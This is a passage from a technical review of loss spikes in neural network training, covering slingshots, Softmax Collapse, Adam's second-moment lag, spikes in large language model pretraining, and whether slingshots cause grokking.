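With the standard loss, training reaches the predicted margin only if that margin is below the cliff. Even float64 training failed to reach it at ε = 10⁻¹⁶, where the predicted margin is just above the float64 cliff. This is strong evidence that the position of the cliff matters, and it suggests why slingshots are common at default settings. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the predicted margin is slightly above the float32 cliff, while at ε = 10⁻⁷ it would be 16.1, slightly below the cliff. The prediction holds only with weight decay, because margins otherwise keep rising, and Thilak and colleagues did see slingshots at ε = 10⁻⁷.

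The bfloat16 runs stalled at the cliff instead of spiking repeatedly, probably because r is still about 0.004 there, so the surviving wrong-class gradients are much larger than ε and keep v from decaying far. Liu and colleagues warn that slingshots could become a serious problem as training moves to lower-precision formats. The lower cliff makes collapse easier to reach, but it didn't lead to more slingshots in this experiment.

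#### Separating the collapse from the drift

Float64 and the corrected loss prevent the collapse itself, so they cannot show whether the drift of W̄ is necessary for the spikes. Subtracting the mean from the logit gradients was meant to test this. It made the gradients sum to zero again, and the spikes disappeared.

But the subtraction also restores part of the missing gradient. Suppose there are ten classes and the wrong ones are equally likely. The collapsed gradients are 0 for the correct logit and r/9 for each wrong one, with a mean of r/10. Subtracting this mean leaves −r/10 and r/90, which is the true gradient at one tenth of its size. When an example falls back below the cliff, its correct-class gradient grows tenfold instead of starting from zero. The subtraction therefore removes the drift and also makes the gradient's return less abrupt, and either change could have prevented the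 spikes.

Barron and colleagues found that this weakened gradient can reduce test accuracy. On addition modulo 31, subtracting the mean gave 98% test accuracy at ε = 10⁻⁸ but only 49% at ε = 10⁻¹², where the margin got stuck near 19. Their corrected loss gave almost 100% at both values of ε.

Batch normalization is better evidence for the role of the drift. It subtracts each feature's average over the batch, so placing it directly before the last layer removes most of h̄. With this placement, the loss stayed at exactly zero, which means the examples had collapsed but no slingshot followed. Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots despite batch normalization, but they used it in the convolutional layers of VGG11, where later ReLU functions can create a new nonzero mean.

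Layer normalization doesn't help because it rescales each example separately, so all the examples can still drift in a common direction. Liu and colleagues found that it made slingshots start earlier. They suggest that when features have a fixed length, a smaller change in their angle can push the margin back below the cliff. Adding a bias to the last layer also made slingshots start earlier.

The drift can also occur without a spike. In the VGG11 run with batches of 256 images, where about half the examples collapsed, h̄ and the logits still grew rapidly late in training. Subtracting W̄ slowed this growth considerably, as did batch normalization before the last layer.

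#### Interventions that leave or replace the spikes

Limiting the logits tests whether underflow causes the slingshots. Underflow happens when a number is too close to zero for the format to represent. In float32, it would set a wrong-class gradient to zero once that logit is about 103 below the largest. Keeping the difference below 100 didn't stop the slingshots. On hardware that treats the very smallest float32 numbers as zero, underflow would start at a difference of about 88, so the limit may not have prevented it. Still, underflow is an unlikely cause, since it would remove the wrong-class gradients that drive the drift.

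Label smoothing lowers the target probability from 1 to a value such as 0.9. With a target of 0.9, the best margin is only ln 9, or about 2.2, so minimizing the loss no longer pushes the margin toward values where rounding errors affect the loss. When Liu and colleagues used label smoothing, slingshots disappeared, but they saw other loss spikes, which they attribute to the edge of stability. Because the optimal probabilities are no longer 0 and 1, the curvature of the loss stays well above zero throughout training.

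After the switch to gradient descent, the loss spiked at nearly the same epoch as under Adam. This fits the growth factor, because gradient descent at a learning rate of 100,000 drives the feedback loop about as fast as Adam does at its limit. But the experiment does not show that the rounding error makes the step harmful, since gradient descent at that learning rate is unstable wherever the curvature exceeds 0.00002.

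### Whether slingshots are an edge-of-stability effect

Liu and colleagues conclude that slingshots are unrelated to the edge of stability, partly because the Hessian vanishes late in training. Their proof splits the Hessian into two parts. One depends on how uncertain the predicted probabilities are, and the other on the difference between those probabilities and the targets. Both go to zero as the predictions approach certainty, provided the derivatives of the network's outputs stay bounded.

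Numerical Feature Inflation casts doubt on this condition. The derivative of a logit with respect to a last-layer weight is the corresponding feature, and in the theory the features grow exponentially while r stays nearly constant. The curvature along the last layer's weights is roughly proportional to r times the squared length of h, so it quadruples if h doubles in length and r is constant. The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but the phase just before a slingshot may not satisfy them.

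Adam's rescaling is another problem for the argument. The gradient and the curvature both shrink in proportion to r. As long as √v shrinks with the gradient and stays above ε, dividing the curvature by √v cancels this factor. If r falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, the raw curvature drops by a factor of 100, but the preconditioned curvature may not change. It starts to fall with r only after √v drops below ε.

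Softmax Collapse can make this worse by removing the largest part of an example's gradient. The exact loss is still curved there, but v no longer accumulates that part, so it decays as if the loss had become flatter. The optimizer then takes larger steps than it would with the exact gradient. In this way, a rounding error could push Adam over its stability limit.

The direction of movement distinguishes the two mechanisms better. Above the stability threshold, a weight overshoots the minimum at each step, so its displacement keeps changing sign. In Numerical Feature Inflation, W̄ and h̄ are multiplied by a number slightly above 1 and keep moving in the same direction. Liu and colleagues' measurements before the spike fit the second pattern. This supports their explanation of the growth phase but does little to explain the spike, which begins only when the correct-class gradient returns.

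The float64 result is much stronger evidence than the Hessian argument. If Adam and the exact loss were enough to cause the spikes, the spikes should still have occurred when the loss was computed more precisely. The network with 20 hidden units is a useful control. Float64 removed its late spikes but not its early ones, so higher precision doesn't suppress instability in general. However, this control is a single narrow network, and Liu and colleagues plotted only its raw Hessian eigenvalue.

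These results show that the rounding error was necessary for the late spikes in the networks tested. The error may still cause those spikes by pushing the preconditioned curvature over the stability limit. Measuring that curvature just before a slingshot, in otherwise identical float32 and float64 runs, would help test this. If the curvature crossed the limit only in float32, the rounding error would be the trigger, and the edge of stability would describe how the loss then rises.

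### What the rounding explanation leaves out

The effect of the learning rate is hard to reconcile with the feedback loop. Liu and colleagues found that smaller learning rates made slingshots more likely, but by their growth factor, smaller learning rates should slow the loop. At η = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the effective learning rate cannot exceed 1,000. With ten classes, W̄ would then need at least 37,000 steps to double, but they trained most of their image classifiers for 10,000 full-batch epochs of one step each. They explain the effect by saying that small steps settle into sharper minima, which doesn't involve the feedback loop. The shorter route that Barron and colleagues describe may be more important at such learning rates.

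Liu and colleagues didn't repeat Thilak and colleagues' experiments with linear networks. Features in these networks can be negative, so the part of the proof that relies on ReLU doesn't apply. A nonzero mean feature could still start the loop, but only a float64 comparison would show whether slingshots in linear networks have the same cause.

The theory also explains little about recovery. After a spike, h̄ and the logits quickly return to their earlier size, while the weight norms stay roughly where they are. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that the large update disrupts an alignment between the layers, so the same inputs produce smaller features even though the weights are as large as before. This gap in the theory is important because the plateau after the spike is part of what defines a slingshot and is also when the features change most.

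Softmax Collapse cannot be the only trigger, since slingshots also occur with hinge loss. Hinge loss doesn't use softmax, and its gradient vanishes without any rounding error.

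## Loss spikes in language model training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text. The loss is cross-entropy over the whole vocabulary, and it stays well above zero because most passages could continue in several ways. Slingshots start only when a network predicts almost all its training examples with near certainty, so they shouldn't occur in pretraining. Loss spikes still occur there, and some teams have discarded thousands of training steps because of them. The best candidate explanations from small networks are a second-moment estimate v that reacts too slowly and gradients that vanish and return, because neither requires the network to have fitted its data.

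### Adafactor and update clipping

Shazeer and Stern (2018), in *Adafactor*, attributed unstable training to an out-of-date second-moment estimate v years before Bai and colleagues analyzed the lag. To save memory, they ran Adam without its first-moment estimate m. On a Transformer for English-to-German translation, this worked as long as the learning rate started low and rose gradually (warm-up). Without warm-up, at β2 = 0.999, the model scored 0.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, while Adam with momentum scored 23.1. Lowering β2 to 0.9 raised the momentum-free score to 15.6. With warm-up, however, the same change lowered the score from 25.6 to 18.4.

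Momentum (m) may matter because it limits the first step after a quiet period. When a gradient returns after v has decayed almost to zero, that step moves a weight by up to 3.2η with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, but by up to 32η with β1 = 0 and the same β2. Momentum spreads the sudden gradient over several steps, so v has some time to grow.

To check whether v was out of date, Shazeer and Stern divided each gradient by √v and took the root mean square over a weight matrix. The result should be close to 1 if v tracks the gradients. It stayed close to 1 with β2 = 0.9 but fluctuated widely with β2 = 0.999. These measurements came from stable runs with warm-up, so an instability cannot have caused the fluctuations.

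Their remedy, update clipping, shrinks the whole update for a matrix when this RMS exceeds a threshold d:

clipped update = update / max(1, RMS/d)

An update-clipping threshold of 1 greatly reduced the instability, but a threshold of 2 did not help. Gradient clipping, which is more common, limits the gradient before Adam divides it by √v, so even a clipped gradient can produce an oversized step if v has decayed.

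In *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023), Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues found the same problem in models trained on images and text. Spikes increased with model size and decreased when β2 was lowered. The out-of-date v was mainly in the patch embedding, the layer that turns pieces of an image into vectors. They added Adafactor's clipping to AdamW instead of switching to Adafactor, which other researchers had found to perform worse than AdamW in large-scale training.

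### PaLM's restarts and vanishing gradients in early layers

*COPUS* (2026) reports that PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, had roughly 20 loss spikes during training. Its developers restarted from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run, about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The spike did not recur. The skipped batches also caused no spike when the developers later trained on them. Bad data alone therefore cannot explain the spikes, which seem to occur only when a batch coincides with a particular state of the weights and optimizer.

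Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, tried to identify that state. They trained models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters using AdamW with β2 = 0.95. The two smallest models had no explosive spikes, the 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable, and the largest spiked often.

In one theory, instability begins when the gradients of some early layers fall far below ε, the small constant in the denominator of Adam's update. Adam then barely moves those layers. Because their weights hardly change and the batches are huge, successive gradients are similar. The distribution of m/√v across a layer's weights, normally bell-shaped, then splits into two peaks near +1 and −1. This has no immediate effect because ε still keeps the updates small.

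Meanwhile the other layers keep learning. Eventually a batch requires a change in the early layers, and their gradients rise above ε. With ε = 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁹ moves a weight by only 0.09η per step, while one of 10⁻⁷ moves it by 0.91η. An entire layer that had been nearly frozen starts to move at almost full speed. Its movement raises the gradients further, which Molybog and colleagues compare to a chain reaction. The spike ends when the gradients vary enough from step to step for the distribution of updates to become bell-shaped again.

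Molybog and colleagues' measurements support parts of this explanation. Around two spikes in the largest model, the early layers' gradients rose one step before the loss did. They also found two-peaked distributions in some layers of the unstable models but in no layer of the two smaller models. However, the distributions sometimes changed from two peaks to one and back without a prominent spike. Molybog and colleagues acknowledge that confirming Adam's role would require similar runs with another optimizer, such as SGD.

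Their argument that two-peaked updates make training diverge is less convincing. It relies partly on the claim that a random vector in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the vector of its signs. For a vector with normally distributed entries, the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.8 regardless of the number of dimensions, so the sign vector still points largely in the gradient's direction. They also conclude that the learning rate would have to shrink in proportion to the number of weights, but this assumes that the Hessian's typical entries stay the same size as a network grows.

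Under the theory, the effect of ε is also hard to predict. Raising ε removed slingshots in small networks. In a large language model, it could freeze more layers, but a returning gradient would also have to be larger to unfreeze them.

### Bai and colleagues' Transformer runs

Bai and colleagues tested their lag explanation on two Transformers trained to predict the next token. The smaller had 8 layers and about 10 million parameters, and was trained on 900,000 synthetic sequences in batches of 2,048. At β2 = 0.999, its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, the norm of v in the embedding and some attention weights shrank by a factor of 0.999 per step, about as fast as β2 allows, and then suddenly rose. They had seen the same decoupling on a quadratic loss.

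Their spike indicator, the preconditioned curvature along the gradient, was noisy because every batch contained different sequences, and it often crossed the stability threshold briefly without a spike. They therefore used its lowest value over three consecutive steps, which exceeded the threshold during all seven spikes and at no other time.

This perfect match is good evidence that sustained instability accompanies the spikes, but it does not show that the spikes can be predicted, because the indicator for each step uses a measurement from the following step. Bai and colleagues devised the indicator after seeing the false alarms in the same run, so a new run would be a stricter test.

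The larger model had 187 million parameters and an architecture like that of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. It was trained on 100 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a text dataset, with β2 set to 0.999, 0.9 or 0.85. Spikes became less frequent as β2 fell. In one spike at β2 = 0.999, between steps 14,250 and 14,400, the gradients in some layers shrank beforehand, and the curvature indicator then exceeded the threshold. All three runs used gradient clipping, so the spikes at 0.999 confirm Shazeer and Stern's point that limiting the gradient does not necessarily limit the step.

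The β2 comparison is the strongest evidence that the lag contributes to spikes in training on real text, but it starts from a β2 value that is unusual today. Bai and colleagues note that many recent large language models already use β2 = 0.95 or lower, and at 0.95 the lag can enlarge individual steps much less. Molybog and colleagues' largest model still spiked at 0.95.

### Zero-loss tokens and growing logits

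Rounding errors also occur in language models, though apparently without slingshots. Liu and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter model on FineWeb, a collection of web text, for 100,000 steps of about 131,000 tokens each. In each step, roughly 4,000 tokens (3%) had a computed loss of exactly zero, the sign of Softmax Collapse. These tokens came from highly predictable phrases. They included "org", which often follows "example." in web addresses, and "last", which appears in forms that ask for a first and last name.

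The other 97% of tokens probably prevent a slingshot by keeping v from decaying, as less confident examples do when image classifiers train on mini-batches. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) also describes Liu and colleagues' result as abnormal logit growth without slingshots.

The language model's mean logit unexpectedly grew larger when the loss was computed in more precise arithmetic. After 100,000 steps, it was 183 with the loss in float32 and 498 with the loss in float64. More precise arithmetic should have slowed the growth, because in the image classifiers, collapsed examples made the mean classifier weight and the mean feature grow in opposite directions.

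Liu and colleagues attribute this to the uneven frequency of words. A few tokens appear very often, which pulls the output weights toward a large common mean even without rounding errors. The features and the mean output weight then reinforce each other in the same direction, and the rounding error partly cancels this growth by pushing them in opposite directions. Removing the mean output weight stabilized the logits, as this explanation implies, but the run does not measure the strength of each effect separately.

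A large mean logit does no harm in exact arithmetic because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But mixed-precision training often computes logits in bfloat16, which can represent only whole numbers near 183 and only even numbers near 498, so rounding can erase small differences between tokens' logits. Many training recipes limit the growth of the mean logit with z-loss, introduced with PaLM, which penalizes large values of the logarithm of softmax's denominator.

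### Current practice and the spikes that remain

The most detailed recent record of loss spikes is *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. It describes the pretraining of six language models, all with AdamW, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.95 and gradient clipping at 1.0. The team counted a spike whenever the loss rose above its running median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. In the table, a rollback is a return to a checkpoint earlier than the most recent one, and "discarded" spikes are those in stretches of training that the team later threw away.

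| Parameters | Peak learning rate | Steps | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 0.0008 | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.0004 | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 0.0003 | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 0.00015 | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion (4 billion active) | 0.0004 | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion (23 billion active) | 0.00014 | 450,000 | 154 | 222 | 40 |

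The "active" figures are for models that use only some of their weights for each token. A lower β2 and gradient clipping don't eliminate spikes. The number of spikes doesn't simply rise with model size, though the learning rates and architectures differ too much for a clean comparison. The models with 3.7 and 36 billion parameters saw the same batches in the same order, yet one had 226 spikes and the other 33. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models also shared their batches, and their spike counts differed about fivefold. As with PaLM, the data alone cannot determine when a run spikes.

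A decaying learning rate may help prevent spikes later in training. In the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, the learning rate fell throughout training, and 91% of spikes came in the first 40% of the run. The other models kept their peak rate, and only 43% to 67% of their spikes came that early. The team suspects that the constant rate caused the later spikes, although the smallest model differed in other ways too. Bai and colleagues' theorem that decay cannot guarantee stability does not rule this out, because it concerns a noiseless quadratic on which the gradients vanish. In a language model, differences between batches keep most gradients well above zero.

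The total gradient norm was almost useless for predicting spikes. In the largest model, it helped only in the last ten steps before a spike, and the team thinks those steps may already be part of the spike. This fits Molybog and colleagues' observation of a one-step lead in a few early layers, which a total over the whole network could easily hide.

Changes to the optimizer's settings can also cause spikes directly. *COPUS* changed the batch size during training and raised the learning rate each time the batch grew. The loss often spiked at these points. *COPUS* attributes the spikes to v still reflecting the old gradients, but larger batches average out noise and so tend to make gradients smaller, which would leave v too large and the steps too short. The sudden increase in the learning rate is a more likely cause, since v needs a few steps to rise and compensate.

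Teams now combine several remedies:

- **Skipping updates:** The developers of Ling, a family of Chinese language models, skip an update when they detect a spike and mix its data into later batches. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that this improved the training loss.
- **Limiting activations:** Four of the K2 models normalize each layer's activations in groups, which limits how large any one of them can become. In the 7-billion model this lowers the limit from 64 to 32. The team found that it substantially improved stability, but this model still needed 43 rollbacks.
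- **Resetting the optimizer:** Halfway through the largest K2 run, the team discarded the optimizer state and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. Rollbacks fell from 29 in the first phase to 11 in the second. The training data changed at the same moment, so the reset may not be the reason.

None of these remedies shows which mechanism causes most spikes in large runs. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists this as an open problem, and its candidates are catapults, crossings of the stability threshold, and escapes from one region of the loss surface.

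### Whether the loss returns to its earlier trend

The loss usually recovers quickly after a spike. In Molybog and colleagues' largest run, it recovered from most spikes within about a dozen steps without intervention. All the spikes in *COPUS* disappeared within a few steps. In the first phase of the largest K2 run, half the spikes in the retained stretches lasted four steps or fewer. In one spike, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and training continued unaffected.

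These figures make recovery look more certain than it is, because teams often intervene before they know whether a run would recover on its own. The main loss plot in Molybog et al. omits the spikes that required skipping batches. In the first phase of the largest K2 run, 69% of the spikes were in discarded stretches of training. Some of these spikes are repeats of the same event, because the count includes every failed attempt to get past it.

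*Every FLOP Counts* reports that wide spikes can push benchmark results close to random guessing, while narrow ones have little effect. In one K2 spike, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The loss had still not returned to normal when the team abandoned that stretch of training, more than 400 steps after the spike began. A rerun from a checkpoint about 2,000 steps before the spike passed the same point without trouble.

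Resuming from a checkpoint shortly before a spike can fail to prevent it. Near step 199,555 of the same phase, the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again almost immediately. Only resuming from step 196,000 got the run past this point, and further spikes followed within about a thousand steps. The run was apparently already vulnerable by step 199,500, and the next few batches triggered the spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* similarly distinguishes immediate triggers from underlying instability. It also describes slow, terminal "time-bomb" spikes that appear only after long training, even in architectures that mostly prevent fast ones.

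A recovered training loss doesn't guarantee that the network performs as well as before. Bai and colleagues trained Transformers to find a marked item in a sequence, using 1,800 training sequences and 200 test sequences. They sorted the spikes by what happened to both losses:

| Type | Before the spike | After the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Both losses falling | Both resume their decline |
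| Benign | Training loss very low, test loss high | Test loss falls rapidly |
| Malignant | Both losses low | Training loss recovers, test loss stops improving |
| Catastrophic | Both losses low | Neither recovers |

All four types of spike occurred when the curvature along the gradient exceeded the stability threshold, so crossing it does not determine which type occurs. Bai and colleagues could tell the types apart only from the loss curves, and they do not know why some spikes are benign and others malignant.

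The benign and malignant types depend on a gap between training and test loss, which arises easily when a network trains repeatedly on the same 1,800 sequences. In pretraining, most batches contain text that is new to the model, so the training loss measures performance on new text fairly well. The training loss returning to its earlier trend after a spike is therefore better evidence of recovery in a language model than in a small network that has memorized its data.

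## Whether slingshots cause grokking

Some of the loss spikes that Bai and colleagues classified were benign, with the test loss falling rapidly afterward. Thilak and colleagues make a stronger claim about slingshots. They argue that without explicit regularization, grokking occurs almost only when slingshots do. To get from their experiments to the conclusion that slingshots *cause* grokking, three things have to be true:

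1. Slingshots and grokking occur together.
2. Settings that remove slingshots also remove grokking.
3. Those settings change nothing else that grokking depends on.

Thilak and colleagues have good evidence that slingshots and grokking occur together in one kind of training, which uses Adam, cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. Their main control is to raise ε, which removes slingshots but doesn't isolate their effect, because it also changes almost every other late step.

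### How often the two occur together

Thilak and colleagues trained their two-layer Transformer on 18 arithmetic datasets and found both slingshots and generalization on all of them. The datasets cover only seven operations, such as addition and a³ + b, with 50% to 80% of the examples used for training. Because every run had slingshots, the results don't show whether the model would have generalized without them.

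In the ε sweep across tasks, no run grokked without slingshots, which is the paper's best evidence for a causal link. Some runs had slingshots but did not grok, so a slingshot isn't sufficient for grokking, at least within the training time allowed.

Because slingshots recur, a late jump in test accuracy will often fall near one by chance, so their timing in a single plot is weaker evidence of causation than it appears. Liu and colleagues found stronger evidence on modular division, where test accuracy rose in steps and each step coincided with a spike. That pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show whether the spikes themselves helped or only ended periods in which the network could not learn.

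The image results are harder to interpret. Thilak and colleagues trained Vision Transformers on 10,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at three learning rates. Test accuracy usually peaked after slingshots had begun, but for some combinations of learning rate and dataset size it peaked before the first one.

Even the majority result is partly due to how the comparison was set up, because "after slingshots had begun" covers everything from the first slingshot to the end of training. If accuracy only fluctuated randomly, and the first slingshot came a fifth of the way through a run, the best checkpoint would fall after it 80% of the time. Test accuracy also tends to improve late in training without any spike, as it did in Soudry and colleagues' convolutional network. A fairer test would compare equally long runs with and without slingshots at the same settings.

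### Why a larger ε is a poor control

Raising ε shrinks the sudden step that causes a slingshot, but it also slows any useful learning from small gradients between slingshots. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ makes each step about 500 times smaller.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* reports that a large ε sometimes stopped grokking before Softmax Collapse did. In those runs, the gradients became so small that ε dominated the denominator of Adam's update, and learning stopped when a smaller ε would have let it continue. A network can therefore fail to grok at a large ε whether or not slingshots help it grok.

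Thilak and colleagues found that the layers before the classifier turned further from their initial direction in runs with slingshots than in runs at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, which had none. In the runs without slingshots, these layers stayed much closer to their initial direction. The researchers suggest that slingshots move the network toward a solution that generalizes. But smaller steps throughout late training would produce the same difference in direction.

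SGD has a similar problem as a control. Thilak and colleagues' SGD runs did not generalize in 1.5 million steps, but SGD lacks Adam's denominator, so its steps shrink along with the gradients. Liu and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate that gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok with cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. At that speed, SGD would fail to grok in 1.5 million steps whether or not slingshots matter, so these runs are almost no evidence that slingshots cause grokking.

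Rounding can also erase small steps, because float32 stores the old weight unchanged when an update is tiny compared with the weight. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* measured this in an MLP trained with SGD on modular addition, and the share of lost updates rose substantially as the gradients shrank. Dividing the learning rate by the gradient's length at each step keeps the steps from shrinking. With that change, SGD showed the same pattern as AdamW without weight decay, in which test accuracy improved until Softmax Collapse stopped it. So plain SGD may lack only adequate step sizes.

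Clipping the gradient is a somewhat better control, because a cap on the gradient's length acts mainly when gradients are large. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, spikes were smaller and generalization was slower with clipping, which suggests that large spikes may speed up grokking. But the spikes never disappeared entirely, and a low cap also changes early training, when gradients are large for reasons unrelated to spikes.

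A cleaner version of the ε experiment would raise ε only at each spike, as Bai and colleagues did in their regression network, and then restore it, so that the small steps between spikes stay the same.

### What a jump does to the test loss

One study of sparse parity tested more directly whether the test loss falls more during a slingshot than during ordinary training. It used the one-hidden-layer network described earlier, trained with AdamW and cross-entropy loss. Across 100 runs, a program marked the start of a slingshot when the training loss rose above 0.1 after dropping below 0.01, and the end when the loss was below 0.01 again.

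The study compared these intervals with intervals of equal length that contained no slingshot. It also took the weights from just before each slingshot and moved them the same distance in a random direction. The table shows the median logarithm of the ratio of test loss afterward to test loss before. The last column assumes natural logarithms.

| Interval | Median log ratio | Approximate fall in test loss |
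|---|---|---|
| Slingshot | −0.438 | 35% |
| Ordinary training | −0.039 | 4% |
| Random jump of equal size | −0.369 | 31% |

The difference between slingshots and ordinary training is statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the difference between slingshots and random jumps is not. That doesn't prove the two are equally good, because the test compares medians and can easily miss a modest difference. Still, a random jump achieved most of the improvement. In this network, much of the benefit seems to come from moving the weights a long way and letting training continue, with no need for a special direction.

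Even this is tentative. The random jump did not change Adam's m and v the way a slingshot does, so the two differed in more than direction. The study also used arbitrary thresholds to define a slingshot and did not test others.

A lower test loss also doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. If a network gives a wrong class a logit 10 above the correct one, the loss on that example is about 10. Shrinking all the logits by 31% lowers the loss to about 6.9, but the answer is still wrong. A random jump could plausibly lower the test loss partly by making an overconfident network less confident. This explanation fits slingshots less well, since the weight norm surges during them, but measuring accuracy would show whether the network gets more answers right.

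The run with optimizer resets ended with a higher test loss than the original run from the same random seed, as one would expect if the jumps helped. But this is only one pair of runs, and the resets changed other steps too.

### Spikes that raise accuracy and spikes that lower it

Barron and colleagues argue that the effect of a slingshot depends on what else controls the size of the weights. They distinguish three situations.

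In experiments with weight decay, slingshots slowed grokking. On addition modulo 31, removing them with the corrected loss made grokking faster in all five seeds.

Without weight decay or layer normalization, a slingshot could sharply reduce test accuracy. In the runs on a² + b², it fell from 61% to 23%. Networks trained with the corrected loss matched these runs up to that point, but had no spike and reached 85%.

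The remaining case has layer normalization before the output layer and no weight decay, which is how they describe Thilak and colleagues' setup. Doubling the weights that feed into layer normalization leaves the output unchanged, because the normalization rescales the features. But a step of a given length then turns the weight vector only about half as far. Each slingshot enlarges the weights, so it effectively lowers the learning rate, and lowering the learning rate late in training often improves test accuracy.

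This explanation is sensible, but Barron and colleagues report no experiment that tests it in isolation, and it doesn't fit all the evidence. Liu and colleagues used neither layer normalization nor weight decay in their main runs on modular division. Under Barron and colleagues' explanation, spikes should be harmful in those runs, but test accuracy rose with each spike until it reached 100%.

The state of the network before the spike may explain the conflict better. On a² + b², the networks were already generalizing when the spike occurred, so it could undo their progress. In the division run, accuracy rose in steps, which suggests that the network learned little between spikes that helped on new problems. A large, random-looking change to the weights should help a stuck network more than an improving one. Nobody has tested this by triggering spikes at different points in the same run, and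 the two experiments also differ in task, architecture and ε.

### Grokking without slingshots

The simplest counterexamples to the idea that grokking needs slingshots come from regularization. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, one-layer Transformers grokked with weight decay alone. Dropout, which switches off a random share of neurons at each training step, also led to grokking in all three seeds when the share was 20% or 50%. An ℓ1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, never led to grokking.

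The same paper's two-layer Transformers did have slingshots, but they did not end up better than its one-layer networks. Three of the five finished with a test loss above 0.01, compared with about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the one-layer networks on the same task. The one-layer results show that slingshots aren't needed for a very good solution. The comparison doesn't show that slingshots hurt, because the extra layer could be responsible for the higher loss.

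To reconcile this with Thilak and colleagues' results, the paper suggests that slingshots may serve as an implicit regularizer when no explicit one is present. A typical one-layer run without weight decay did not grok, so something else has to take the place of weight decay if a run groks without it.

#### Fixed-length features and weights

Thilak and colleagues themselves found another substitute. They scaled each class's weight vector and each example's feature vector to length 1, so that a logit depended only on the angle between them:

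logit = cos(angle) / τ

The temperature τ sets how large the logits can get. With τ = 0.25, the Transformer reached high validation accuracy on modular division late in training, without visible instability. It also generalized almost perfectly on multiplication.

At this temperature, every logit lies between −4 and 4, so a wrong class's logit can be at most 8 below the correct one. With 97 classes, the network must therefore assign at least 3% of the probability to wrong answers, which keeps the loss from approaching zero and makes Softmax Collapse impossible.

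The network also generalized on subtraction, but instability appeared very late in training. Softmax Collapse cannot have caused that instability. This is another sign that there is more than one kind of late instability, and that grokking doesn't depend on any particular one.

#### StableMax

The regularizers above all limit the weights or logits in some way. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* asked whether networks would grok without any regularization if Softmax Collapse never happened. To test this, it replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

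s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

The paper's StableMax function computes the probability of a class by dividing s of its logit by the sum of s over all classes. With logits of 18, 0 and 0, where the first belongs to the correct class, ordinary softmax in float32 gives a loss of exactly zero. StableMax turns the same logits into 19, 1 and 1, so the correct class gets a probability of 19/21, or 0.90, and the loss is 0.10. If the correct logit is z and a single wrong one is −z, z has to reach about 4,100 before the wrong class's term is lost to float32 rounding in the sum.

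The test network was an MLP with two hidden layers of width 200. With ordinary softmax and no weight decay, it stayed at chance when it trained on 40% of the equations modulo 113. With StableMax, it grokked on three common grokking tasks, still without weight decay. The weight norm grew substantially in these runs, so grokking doesn't require the weights to shrink.

But StableMax changes more than the rounding error. Its gradients fade much more slowly as the network becomes confident, which could by itself help learning. It also lowered the accuracy of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, from 69.3% to 65.9%. The classifier was presumably far from Softmax Collapse for most of its training, so the new loss must have affected learning in some other way. The grokking result shows that a network can grok without regularization or the usual trigger for slingshots, but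 it is weaker evidence that Softmax Collapse was the only thing preventing grokking before.

Two other changes in the same paper led to grokking without weight decay. One added the size of the logits to the loss, which is itself a kind of regularization. The other replaced the exponential with a quadratic approximation, 1 + x + x²/2. Label smoothing prevented Softmax Collapse but kept the network from generalizing fully.

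#### Orthogonal-gradient training

Avoiding Softmax Collapse doesn't remove the long delay before generalization. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* attributes that delay to scaling up the weights along their current direction, which it calls naïve loss minimization. Scaling the weights this way lowers the loss without changing any prediction. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction rose as high as 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

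The paper's remedy, written ⊥Grad, removes that part of the gradient. If w is the vector of all weights and g is the gradient, the optimizer uses

g⊥ = g − ((w·g)/(w·w))·w

What remains is perpendicular to w. A small step along −g⊥ still lowers the loss unless g⊥ is zero, and the squared length of the weight vector grows only by η²·|g⊥|² per step, which is tiny when η is small. (With Adam, dividing by √v afterward tilts the step, so the update is exactly perpendicular only for plain gradient descent.)

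On subtraction modulo 113, a Transformer trained with the SGD version of ⊥Grad reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. An MLP on modular addition generalized sooner with ⊥Grad than with the best weight decay setting tested. In both cases, test accuracy rose almost together with training accuracy, with hardly any of the delay that defines grokking.

SGD has no second-moment estimate, so the usual kind of slingshot cannot occur. The network trained with SGD still found a solution that generalizes, and it did so hundreds of times sooner than the networks that Thilak and colleagues studied, though on a different task.

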